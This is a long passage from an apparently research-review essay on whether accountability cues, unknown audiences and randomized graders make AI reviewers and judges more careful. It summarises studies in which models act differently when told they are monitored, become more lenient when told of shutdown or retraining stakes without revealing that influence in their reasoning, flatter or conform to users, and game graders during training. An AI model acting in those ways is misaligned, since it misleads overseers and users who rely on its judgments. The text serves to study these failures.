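In an experiment with 136 auditors, Bagley compared those who answered to nobody, to one reviewer and to several parties. Auditors with several audiences were more anxious about being judged, but she could not show that this anxiety affected their work on either a simple or a complex task. Her experiment did not give the audiences conflicting views, so it is a better test of the strain of having many reviewers than of the value of disagreement among them.

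Joint audits, in which two firms audit the same company together, also give each auditor another audience. The European Commission suggested that they would make auditors more sceptical by increasing accountability. But Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander report in *Who's Watching?* that research on past audits does not show that joint audits are of higher quality. Two firms with the same training and the same client may well want the same answer, in which case the auditor has no extra disagreement to anticipate.

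## Whether telling an AI reviewer it will be held to account makes it more careful

The developer of an AI reviewer can try adding a sentence such as "a senior engineer will question you about this review" to the model's instructions. This is easier than changing how people work, which an audit firm has to do if it wants to hide a partner's opinion.

Tetlock's subjects wrote more complex thoughts when they were promised a conversation, before any conversation had taken place. A sentence of instructions might have the same effect on a model that reviews code, even though the model usually never has to justify its verdict to anyone.

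### Why a sentence might work

Language models learn by predicting text, and much of that text comes from people who expected criticism. Mathematicians write proofs for referees, lawyers draft briefs that the other side will attack, and engineers explain their changes to colleagues who can reject them. When a text shows signs that its writer expected a critical reader, it often also raises objections and answers them. An instruction that mentions a critical reader might therefore lead a model to produce the same kind of reasoning, even if the model has no reputation to protect.

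The reasoning could then change the verdict, because a model produces its text piece by piece and each piece depends on what came before. If the model first considers in writing whether a number in line 12 could be zero, its verdict can take the answer into account. A model that gives its verdict first would lose this benefit, much as Tetlock's students did when they marked their positions before writing.

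One weakness in this argument is that people who write for critics have usually made up their minds. A lawyer's brief raises objections to defeat them, and it seldom includes the doubts that made the lawyer drop a weaker argument. A model that imitates such writing might produce defensive bolstering instead of self-criticism. Writing for critics also tends to be long, formal and full of hedges, and a model can imitate those features without finding any errors.

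The nearest published version of the argument seems to be in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* by Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025). They suggest that cues such as "your reasoning will be reviewed" probably appear in the training data alongside longer explanations, a cautious tone and strict formatting. But they offer this to explain why such cues change how a model presents its answers without making it more competent, whereas a developer who wants better reviews hopes the cues will improve competence too.

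No one appears to have tested this directly by giving a model the same work with a known audience, with an unknown audience and with no audience. The published experiments vary related conditions, mostly whether someone is watching.

### Notices that someone is watching

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) describes the largest of these experiments, which tested 11 models in December 2025. Mehta put misleading hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether the models mentioned them in their written reasoning. Some hints tagged a wrong answer as verified. Others were social, such as "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." A code reviewer faces something similar when a programmer writes that a faulty change has passed every test.

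Mehta told all the models to think step by step. For some questions, Mehta added that their reasoning was "being monitored and logged for research purposes" and should be accurate. The models mentioned the hint in 21.8% of answers with this notice and 20.7% without it, a difference well within chance. The effect may differ between models. Claude Opus 4 mentioned hints more often with the notice (15.0% with it, 7.0% without), while GPT-5.2 almost never mentioned them in either case (0.5% with it, 2.0% without). But among 11 models, one or two such differences could easily arise by chance.

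Mentioning a hint is also different from resisting it. In a follow-up with 220 trials for each instruction, Mehta measured accuracy as well.

| Instruction | Correct answers | Answers that followed the misleading hint |
|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| The same, with a monitoring notice | 44.1% | 35.0% |
| The same, with an order to check for hints and report them | 27.7% | 53.2% |

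The monitoring notice made no clear difference to either figure. Ordering the model to report hints raised the rate of mentions to 100% in the main experiment, but in the follow-up, accuracy was much lower with this order. Mehta did not match the questions across the three groups, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the drop. The rest may be a form of the dilution effect, since a model that has to discuss a misleading hint may give it more weight.

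In another follow-up, Mehta gave the same order with questions that contained no hints, and counted reports of hints in 68.2% of the answers. That figure may be too high, because a program counted an answer as reporting a hint if it contained any of a list of words, including "hint" and "notice". An answer that began "I notice no hints here" would have counted, unless the program allowed for negatives, which the paper does not mention. The same problem could have inflated the 100%.

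Mehta also tried stronger notices on a smaller set of models. The wording closest to accountability, that a safety researcher would review the reasoning, gave a rate of 30.5%, against 33.2% for the plain notice. A warning that hidden influences would be flagged gave 39.1%, and all the wordings combined gave 39.5%. The largest gain is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance. The warning about hidden influences also reveals what the monitor is looking for, so the monitor is more like a known audience than an unknown one.

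None of these notices said that the model would have to answer questions. Most said only that someone was watching, and some said that someone would evaluate its reasoning. An informal blog experiment, *Are LLMs less racist when they have to explain themselves?* (2024), instead tested the effect of requiring a model to give reasons. A model that had to explain its decisions about rental applicants was 8% less biased overall between couples of different races. The author thought this result justified more experiments but no definite conclusion. The model had to write its explanation straight away, so the experiment did not test the effect of expecting questions later.

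### Changes in style

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether artificial intelligence is conscious. Depending on the debate, the instructions said that university researchers, unnamed observers, or an automated auditor was evaluating the discussion, that researchers would read it without evaluating it, or that nobody was watching.

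The measure of vocabulary was the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Between the first round and the last, this ratio rose by 24.9% when university researchers were evaluating the debate, 20.6% when nobody was watching, and 17.7% when researchers would only read it. Only the 24.9% and 17.7% increases differed reliably from each other. Messages were longest when researchers would only read them, but only by about 3%.

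The results do not establish Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's conclusion that human evaluators affect a model's style more than an automated auditor does, because the figure for the automated auditor (22.2%) was not reliably different from any of the others. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo also read the debates and judged the arguments equivalent in content, although the models under evaluation used numbered lists and headings while the unobserved ones wrote in more flowing prose. Questions about machine consciousness have no known correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether observation made the models more accurate.

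Ahmed and colleagues gave arithmetic and calendar problems with known answers to GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can run. One version of the instructions said "your reasoning will be reviewed, show steps", and the other asked for only the final answer, as briefly as possible. The model wrote over a thousand more characters of reasoning when told it would be reviewed. Its accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower at the medium reasoning setting and 8.3 points higher at the high setting. With 24 runs of each version, those differences amount to one fewer correct answer at medium and two more at high. Even a large gain would have been hard to interpret, because the instructions also differed in how much reasoning they asked for.

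The same researchers ran a second comparison on similar problems, with instructions that praised either caution or confident brevity. This comes closer to varying what an audience is known to want. At the high setting, the model got 19 of 24 problems right when the instructions praised caution and 16 when they praised confidence. At the medium setting, it got 15 right either way. Over both settings, the model gave eight wrong answers without expressing doubt when the instructions praised confidence, and four when they praised caution. A reviewer that expresses doubt can be more useful to an editor than one that is confidently wrong, but praising caution improved how the model reported its uncertainty more than how well it solved problems.

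In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *The Impact of Stated Reasoning Monitoring on Sycophantic Response Tendencies in LLMs*, Ruesink (2026) tested whether telling a model that its reasoning would be monitored made it less inclined to agree with the user. Ruesink gave Google's Gemma 4 26B four versions of each of 625 trivia questions, one neutral and three in which the user expressed a belief about the answer. Ruesink then repeated them all with the sentence "Your reasoning steps will be monitored."

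The notice did not significantly change how often the model changed its answer to agree with the user. There was little to improve, since a wrong suggestion from the user turned a correct answer into a wrong one less than 5% of the time. Accuracy on the neutral questions was 92.6% with or without the notice. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the notice and by 2.9 points with it, but this difference was not significant (p = .07).

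The only significant gain in accuracy came when the user had already suggested the right answer. Agreeing with the user would have produced the right answer in that case, so the gain is poor evidence of independent judgment.

The model's tone changed more clearly. A second model rated how much each answer flattered the user's belief, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). When the user was right, the average fell from 1.78 to 1.44 with the notice, and it fell by smaller but significant amounts in the other two cases. The ratings are imperfect because the most common human rating matched the second model's on only 8 of 12 answers. Still, an editor who judged the first model by its tone would think the notice had made it more independent, although its answers had hardly changed.

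### High stakes are not accountability

A developer might instead stress how much depends on the review, which raises the stakes without requiring the reviewer to justify its verdict to anyone. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of stakes on three AI judges that rated other models' answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge saw the same answers under four sets of instructions, and nobody was going to question its ratings under any of them. One set mentioned no consequences. The others said that models with low scores would be retrained, that models with low scores would be shut down, or that models with high scores would be used by millions of people.

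A version of DeepSeek-R1 showed the largest drop on the two safety benchmarks. It flagged 33.1% of borderline harmful answers when it was told of no consequences, and 23.3% when it was told that high-scoring models would reach millions of people. A conscientious human judge would probably become stricter on learning this, and Gupta and colleagues had expected the models to do the same. They speculate that training has made models avoid conflict whenever a judgment seems to matter.

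They focus on the harmful answers that the judges missed, but in most cases the judges also flagged fewer sound answers, so part of the change is a general drop in flagging. The table therefore gives discrimination, in percentage points, between borderline harmful and sound answers in HarmBench, one of the two safety benchmarks.

| Judge | No consequences | Retraining | Shutdown | Use by millions |
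|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.7 | 25.4 | 26.0 | 27.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 23.7 | 20.0 | 25.3 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.7 | 20.7 | 20.0 | 15.9 |

The judges mostly became more lenient and worse at telling harmful answers from sound ones, with discrimination falling in eight of the nine comparisons. On WildGuard, the other safety benchmark, discrimination changed by less than three points in eight of nine comparisons and fell by 9.4 points in the ninth.

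The leniency was also much clearer on HarmBench. Across all types of answer, the judges flagged fewer answers in 30 of 36 comparisons on HarmBench. On WildGuard, they flagged fewer in only 16 of 36 and more in 13. Gupta and colleagues report an average drop across the two benchmarks of 2.2 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge and the consequence, but their detailed results give smaller averages, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. Stakes can therefore make a judge more lenient, but the usual effect is much smaller than 9.8 points and depends on the material.

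The requested format may have contributed, since the judges had to state a verdict before giving a one-sentence reason. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the other two judges had no room to consider objections first. Even DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gave no sign of the influence. A search of 4,560 judgments found no words connected with retraining, shutdown or deployment, so an overseer reading that reasoning would not have found an explanation for the missed answers.

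Accountability also reduced people's overconfidence, while higher stakes increased it. A developer who writes "this is a critical safety audit, and an expert will question your verdict" combines the two, so mentioning the stakes could cancel any benefit of mentioning the expert.

Telling a model what its judgments are for can bias them too. *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, a study of financial prediction, had models produce measures of sentiment and competition that were meant to be independent of their later use. When the researchers revealed that the measures would help predict stock returns or earnings, the measures shifted toward that goal. They predicted better before the model's knowledge cutoff but no better after it, possibly because the model was drawing on outcomes it already knew. A reviewer that knew its scores would be used to predict citations might similarly favour a paper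 it already knew to be famous. An instruction about accountability should therefore say that someone will ask about the judgment without saying what the judgment is for.

### Models that already know the experiment

Few of the students in Tetlock's experiments are likely to have known what psychologists expected of them, but language models have probably learned from descriptions of those experiments and their results. A model might therefore write more balanced reasoning for an unknown audience because the subjects in the published accounts did.

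*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) shows how much this could matter, using Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. Asch's subjects had to say which of three lines matched a fourth after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of people's answers in such experiments agree with the group. Bose gave models a written version, with scripted participants in place of the actors.

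When the instructions presented this as a routine group task, gpt-oss-120B, a larger relative of the model that Ahmed and colleagues used, never conformed. When the instructions described it as a replication of the Asch experiment, the model conformed 83.3% of the time, sometimes stating the correct length before choosing the group's answer. When Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols, the model still conformed 39.2% of the time if the experiment was named, and never otherwise. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed in either case.

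Bose points out that the instructions named the experiment, so the model need not have recognised it. The model may have taken "conformity experiment" as a request to conform. Naming an effect also does not always produce it. Bose found almost no sunk-cost effect (the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it), whether or not the instructions named the effect.

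Reading about a bias can also change a model's choices. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They offered GPT-4o a series of bets and estimated how much weight it gave losses relative to gains, where 1 means equal weight. The estimate was 1.09 when the model had read nothing beforehand. It rose to 1.79 after the model read the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, even though the abstract presented loss aversion as a bias. It was 1.04 after the model read an abstract reporting almost no loss aversion. Qwen2.5-72B's choices changed much less.

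However, Yechiam and Tarabeih had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that copied the behaviour described in the abstract was arguably following that instruction. The abstracts were also part of the model's input, and a paper that appeared once in its training data may have much less influence. The result is most relevant to a developer whose instructions explain that people think more self-critically when they do not know their audience's views, because a model may respond to that explanation by sounding self-critical.

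Scores for integrative complexity would be especially easy to raise in this way, because they depend only on the form of the reasoning. Discrimination is harder to fake, because knowing how Tetlock's subjects behaved will not help a model identify which line of an unfamiliar program is wrong. If imitating a careful reviewer led the model to find more faults, the program's owner would have little reason to object.

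The owner would still need to check whether the benefit persists when the wording or material changes. In another of Bose's tests, the instructions named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. Llama 3.3 70B then conformed 46.2% of the time with Asch's lines, but only 3.8% with the invented symbols.

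## Whether an AI model can face an audience whose views it does not know

Leaving an audience's views out of a model's instructions may not keep the model from guessing them. Tetlock's students heard nothing about their partner's politics and had little other information to guess from. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of text who asks which questions and what they like to hear. If its instructions say that a senior engineer will question it about a review, it may guess that senior engineers like short reviews, or that the team wants to release the program this week. It may then conform to its guess as readily as to a stated opinion.

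This worry depends on two claims. The first is that models conform to an audience's known views, and the second is that they guess a silent audience's views and act on the guess. The evidence for the first claim is much better.

### How models respond to a stated opinion

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,608 factual questions to 14 models that anyone can download. They asked each question with no opinion from the user, with a correct opinion, or with a wrong one, and worded the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was wrong. Larger models abandoned correct answers less often, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested a different wrong answer.

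The most damaging wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points lower than with the question alone. The next most damaging wording, which attributed the answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points. The word "we" may not explain the whole drop, because a model can reasonably answer a question about what "we" think by repeating what the user has just said. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may change the task.

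One of the other wordings came close to accountability. The user gave an opinion and then added "I will be evaluating your response." Accuracy was within two points of its level when the user followed the opinion with "I always trust AI expertise" instead. This suggests that announcing an evaluation changes little when the prompt already gives the evaluator's answer. Seo and colleagues did not test an unknown audience, because every prompt that announced an evaluation also included the user's opinion.

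A model can also adopt a wrong answer without any audience. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, had six small models answer a question, read six lines that all gave the same wrong answer, and answer again. When the lines came from a panel of expert professors, the models abandoned 79.4% of their correct answers. When the lines had no named source, they still abandoned 66.5%, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to double-check. About four fifths of the apparent deference to the experts therefore occurred without them. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on gave a lower figure (57.4%) than leaving them unlabelled.

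If large models behave similarly, hiding who holds an opinion will help less than removing the opinion, for example by turning the author's claim into a question. The result also makes it harder to call this behaviour conformity in Tetlock's sense, because his students shifted toward the views of a partner they expected to meet, while these models shifted toward the view in a repeated sentence.

In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on a question with no right answer, whether a meeting room should display a banana or an apple. The instructions gave each model one preference and its colleagues the other. Four models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public than when it was secret. Five did so more often when told that the vote would be used in their performance review than when told that it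 would not. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the public ballot but responded strongly to the performance review.

This is the closest test of accountability to an audience with known views, and here the prospect of evaluation did matter. It may matter more for fruit preferences than for facts because no evidence contradicts a preference. The instructions never said who would conduct the performance review or which fruit that person preferred. The models seem to have treated their colleagues' preference as the safe one, which suggests that a model may assume an evaluator with unknown views shares whatever views it has been shown.

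### Pressure on current models

Most of these findings come from small or older models. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested nine current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model worked for an auditor and estimated an amount in a manufacturer's accounts, such as the allowance for customers who would not pay. The client's figure was $1.1 million lower than the audit team expected. The client explained the gap with two items of equal size but documented only one, so the evidence supported an estimate halfway between the two figures. Wang analysed the 371 of 432 trials in which the models reached that estimate.

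The partner in charge of the audit, a fellow associate, or the client's chief financial officer then claimed in a message, without offering evidence, that the estimate was too high or too low.

When the financial officer wanted a lower estimate, which would have raised the client's reported profit, the models lowered it in only 2 of 371 trials. The six OpenAI and Anthropic models also rarely lowered it when the partner or the associate wanted a lower figure, doing so in 10 of 538 trials. But two of the open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, lowered it for the partner in 81 of 86 trials. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were more willing to raise the estimate, and did so in 25% of trials when the partner called it too low and 19% when the associate did, compared with 4% when a neutral message asked them to confirm or revise it.

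Wang also had the partner hint at a promotion and the financial officer hint at a job. The models gave way in 52 of 1,484 trials with a hint, compared with 194 trials that had an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Most of the models often referred the matter to someone more senior instead, especially when the hint came from the client.

The strongest current models no longer follow whatever their audience says, at least in a task with clear professional rules, so hiding the audience's views would prevent less conformity. However, the challengers in Wang's experiment spoke only after the model had made its estimate. Wilks found that human auditors read the evidence differently when they heard the partner's view beforehand, and Wang's experiment could not have detected that effect in models.

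A model may also keep its conclusion but change its tone. In *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), models analysed data for users who wanted a particular kind of result. Some of the data had a confounding factor that ruled out a simple conclusion. With this data, the models never changed their factual claims for harshly negative users, but they changed their tone in 25 of 30 responses, mostly by hedging more and sounding more defensive. With neutral users, they changed their tone in 2 of 30.

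### What models guess about a silent questioner

Researchers often give language models political questionnaires and find that the answers lean left. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked whether this is partly because models infer who is asking. They gave six models from five developers questions from three standard political questionnaires, varying only how the prompt described the questioner. One version began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another described the questioner as a progressive Democrat, and the default version gave no description.

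The study's main measure used 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. Each of the model's answers was compared with those of real Democrats and real Republicans to see which it was closer to. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, the models first had to say which option the questioner wanted to hear, then give their own answer.

| Questioner | Model's answer closer to Democrats' (range across six models) | Model guesses that the questioner wants the Democrats' option (average) |
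|---|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Naming a conservative questioner lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats' by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and put every model on the Republican side. Naming a progressive questioner raised that share by only 10 to 17 points. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the default questionnaire already implies a questioner who wants left-leaning answers, so naming a progressive adds little.

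Leaving out an audience's views may not make them unknown to an AI model. The models' guesses about the default questioner were fairly consistent, and each model chose the Democrats' option in between 60% and 93% of its guesses. When asked to describe in their own words who was probably asking, models named a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of 353 descriptions, and 91% mentioned the multiple-choice format as a clue.

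The experiment shows clearly that models adapt to a questioner who states a political identity, but its evidence that they adapt to a guess about an unidentified questioner's views is weaker. A model that leaned left by default and agreed with anyone who named a party would produce the same lopsided result, because its answers would change little for a progressive questioner. The models' guess about what the questioner wanted may also have come from the answer they rated best, in which case the guess did not cause the answer.

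The follow-up tests give mixed evidence on whether the models' default answers were mainly an attempt to please a left-leaning academic. When Törnberg and Schimmel told the models that the questioner was a university researcher studying language models, the results stayed within five points of the default, which is consistent with the models already answering as if to a researcher. But if the default answers were mainly meant to please such a person, they should have changed when the questioner was someone else. On the 30 most partisan questions, describing the questioner as a retiree who had received the survey by post moved answers away from Democrats' by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican. Describing the questioner as a student doing homework made practically no difference. The simpler explanation is that much of the lean does not depend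 on who is asking, though the models may instead have treated retirees and students as wanting left-leaning answers too.

The models also rated the default questioner 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), close to the midpoint. They picked the Democrats' option as the one the questioner wanted, even though they did not describe the questioner as a Democrat.

Törnberg and Schimmel consider the objection that a model may read "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. They reply that the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right when answering the conservative (a correlation of 0.80), whereas they would expect models with firm commitments to resist such an instruction. But such a correlation would also appear if the phrase led all the models to similar conservative answers, because those that started furthest left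 would have to move furthest. With only six models, the correlation is also not quite significant at the usual threshold.

### What gives an audience's views away

A model has less need to guess an audience's views when its input contains clues about them. A developer who wants to hide those views has at least four kinds of clues to look for.

Many chatbots keep notes on their users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students and had models condense it into a profile of each student. They then asked models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any wrongdoing by the narrator about 45 percentage points more often with a profile than without one, and Claude Sonnet 4 about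 33 points more often. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Giving the models the full conversations instead of the profile had much smaller effects on Gemini and Claude (12 and 2 points). The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of the difference.

The way people word a request can suggest what they want to hear. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models what they assumed about people who wrote to them with personal problems. The most common two-word phrase in the replies was "seeking validation". The researchers also showed people questions that seemed to invite reassurance. People thought the asker mainly wanted comfort or reassurance in 94% of cases when the question was put to another person, but in only 58% when it was put to an AI. The models' guesses were closer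 to what people want from each other, so a model can conform to a wish its user doesn't have.

Cheng and colleagues could make models more or less flattering by adjusting the internal signals associated with their assumptions about the user. The adjustments affected factual answers less strongly and less consistently. A programmer who writes "I'm rather proud of this function, could you check it?" may therefore get a kinder review that still mentions the fault. Cheng and colleagues also found that asking a model to spell out its assumptions about the user could make its next answer more sycophantic. An instruction to think about what the audience might want could therefore cause the conformity it was meant to prevent.

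A model can guess a user's opinion from a label, such as a job title or an employer. When Törnberg and Schimmel described the questioner as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, answers moved to the right, though less than for the self-described conservative. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared labels with stated opinions in 13 models. They gave the models news events with evidence for both political sides, and added a description of the user's political group, an opinion, both or neither. With only the description, a model had to guess the user's opinion before it could agree with it. The models that shifted most toward stated opinions were not necessarily those that shifted most toward guessed ones. Developers therefore still have to test an AI reviewer with labels alone, even if they have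 shown that it resists stated opinions.

**Other people's comments.** A code reviewer often sees what colleagues have already written about a change. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six AI judges rate the same answers with and without the comments of six other people. One judge gave higher ratings when the comments were correct and lower ones when they were wrong, four did the opposite, and one showed little change. The comments therefore changed most judges' ratings, in a direction that would have been hard to predict. The measure does not show whether the judges sided with the comments, because it does not account for whether the answer being rated agreed with the comments.

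An AI judge can be swayed by a false claim even when it can check the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two AI judges examined the same database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false note from a supposed expert who had screened the work. That judge scored the transfer 0.70 and failed it, while the other gave it 0.99.

Even if all these clues were removed, the task itself could still hint at the audience's views. A request to review code before a release suggests that someone wants to release it. A model can also learn a grader's tastes during training, and changing the instructions will not remove what it learned.

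### Whether a guess rules out self-criticism

An uncertain guess about the audience's views weakens a model's motive for self-criticism, but the model may still have a reason to consider both sides. Tetlock's theory can be extended to this case. Suppose a reviewer is 75% sure that the editor likes a paper. If the reviewer simply praises it, there is a 25% chance of facing a sceptical editor unprepared. Looking for objections is then worthwhile if the embarrassment would be more than four times as bad as the effort. If the reviewer is 95% sure, the embarrassment would have to be more than twenty times as bad.

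The 75% in Törnberg and Schimmel's follow-up is the share of replies that named the Democrats' option, and every reply had to name an option. It doesn't measure confidence, because a model that is barely surer of one option than of the others can still choose it every time. Measuring confidence would mean asking the model for probabilities, preferably in a separate conversation so that the question doesn't affect the review. If the probabilities were close to even, the model would effectively not know its audience's views.

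Jain and colleagues had two models explain political issues to the 38 students, with and without the students' earlier conversations. The explanations came closer to a student's own views only when the model could describe those views accurately. This shows that bad guesses fail to please users, but it does not show that models ignore such guesses or that uncertain guesses do little harm. The students rated how close each explanation came to their real views, so if a model had mistaken a conservative for a liberal and slanted its explanation to the left, the rating would not have risen, although the model would still have been conforming to the views it had guessed.

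The arithmetic also depends on the reviewer wanting to save effort and avoid embarrassment. That describes a busy academic fairly well, but it is unclear whether a language model has anything like either motive. A model might follow even a weak guess about the audience's views, or it might consider both sides however strong the guess. Nobody seems to have measured how self-critical a model's reasoning is at different levels of certainty about those views.

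The other reply is that people also guess what an unknown audience thinks, and can still criticize their own reasoning. Tetlock's 1983 subjects may have assumed that their unknown partner was liberal, and the auditors in the 2016 experiment by Duh and colleagues guessed that their unknown manager mostly believed the client, yet both groups considered both sides. Törnberg and Schimmel compare their result with survey research, where people's answers vary with what they perceive about the interviewer.

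This is a good answer to the claim that models cannot, in principle, face an unknown audience, but it is less reassuring for anyone who uses one model for thousands of reviews. Human reviewers make different guesses about the audience, so some of their errors cancel out when an editor consults several. Copies of one model are likely to make similar guesses when given the same instructions, and Törnberg and Schimmel found that even models from different developers mostly guessed in the same direction.

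What a model guesses about its audience also matters. A model that assumes its audience wants the truth has a reason to look for it, and Lerner and Tetlock listed an audience's interest in accuracy among the conditions under which accountability helps. A model may also assume that its audience wants severity. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in Wang's experiment mostly refused to lower a correct estimate but sometimes agreed to raise it, which was just as wrong, perhaps because caution is respectable in auditing. An AI reviewer that expects its silent overseer to prefer caution may flag more sound work along with the faulty, and hiding the overseer's opinion would not prevent this.

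## Training an AI reviewer against graders it cannot predict

A model that trains against a grader can learn that grader's views even if its instructions leave them out. Suppose the grader gives the highest scores to reviews that raise exactly three objections. After enough rounds, the model will probably raise three objections to everything. A single fixed grader therefore resembles a known audience, like a partner whose preferences an auditor has learned over years of working under them.

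One remedy is to keep changing the grader, as some organisations rotate their reviewers. Whether this makes the model more careful depends on what the graders disagree about.

### What a random grader rewards

Let y be the review and Rₐ(y) the reward that grader a gives it. With one fixed grader, training pushes the model toward the review with the highest Rₐ(y). If the developer draws a grader at random each time, and the model can't tell which one it has, training pushes it toward the review with the highest average reward over the graders, written Eₐ[Rₐ(y)].

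Suppose the review is a single score, and three graders have target scores of 3, 6 and 9 for every paper. Each grader subtracts the squared difference between its target and the model's score. A score of 6 loses 9, 0 and 9 points, an average of 6. A score of 3 loses 0, 9 and 36 points, an average of 15, and a score of 9 also loses 15 on average. The model therefore gets the best average result by always giving a 6, which it can do without reading the paper.

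Suppose a paper has ten points that could be wrong, and checking each one lowers the reviewer's reward by 1, perhaps because the developer penalises long reasoning. The grader tests two of the points and rewards the reviewer for each of those it has checked. A reviewer that knows which two will check only those. If the grader picks them at random, each point has a 0.2 chance of being tested. If the reward for checking a tested point is 10, each check adds 2 on average before the penalty of 1, so the reviewer does best to check all ten points. If the reward is 4, each check adds only 0.8 on average, which is less than the penalty, so the reviewer does best to check nothing.

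The graders who want 3, 6 and 9 differ in taste, and nothing in the paper helps the reviewer please them. The grader who tests two points always rewards correctness, so the reviewer is unsure only about which points it will test. A developer should therefore make it unpredictable which fault the grader will test, and keep correctness as the standard.

We must set the rewards carefully, because a reviewer can guess instead of checking. Suppose the grader rewards a correct verdict on each tested point, and one point in ten is faulty. A reviewer that calls every point sound is then right nine times in ten, so checking is worthwhile only if the reward for a correct verdict is more than 50. If the grader chooses its tests so that half the tested points are faulty, the threshold falls to 10. Rewarding the reviewer only for the faults it flags would be worse, because it could flag everything.

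Random testing also saves the grader work, but it doesn't give the model more incentive to check if the average rewards are the same. For example, a grader that tests two of ten points at random, with a reward of 10 for each, gives the same rewards on average as one that tests all ten with a reward of 2 for each, and it does a fifth of the work.

For the same reason, drawing graders at random cannot remove a mistake they all make. Suppose each grader wants the score q + b + eₐ, where q is the score the paper deserves, b is an error that all the graders share, and eₐ is a personal error that averages zero across graders. With squared penalties, the reviewer minimizes its expected penalty by answering q + b, because only the personal errors average out.

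### Many tastes and no check on the facts

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win the approval of a varied audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each compared two versions of every message and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the majority's choice, and in one variant also trained them to predict what the audience thought of each version.

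With this variant, Qwen's posts beat those of the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons. The share of the 1,024 test posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, as judged by another model that also saw the original articles. Across both models and both training methods, harmful behaviour increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exceptions were Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell while approval rose.

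Some of the increases are too small to mean much. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to only about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. The paper's abstract reports this rise alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods.

The simulated people saw the messages without the product descriptions or articles behind them, so they could not reward accuracy, however much their tastes differed. Human participants still preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the untrained model's in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the approval carried over to a new audience. Pleasing new graders is therefore weak evidence of quality if they lack the facts too. For example, twenty editors who haven't read a proof may all admire a review that misses the proof's division by zero.

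### Errors that graders share

Graders who do judge correctness can still be wrong in the same way. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". In many of the 814 training runs, the grader was another language model of similar size that did not see the correct answer.

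These graders tended to give lower ratings to correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist. Llama's 750 training questions included 12 of this kind that it answered correctly, and one grader, at a strict threshold, rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on new questions and refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known, including Rome for the Roman Empire. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it named 94% of the refused capitals correctly.

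Yue and Vance also showed that those few verdicts caused the refusals. They built a more lenient grader and changed only its verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the other former capitals when the grader accepted all twelve, and 90% when it rejected them all.

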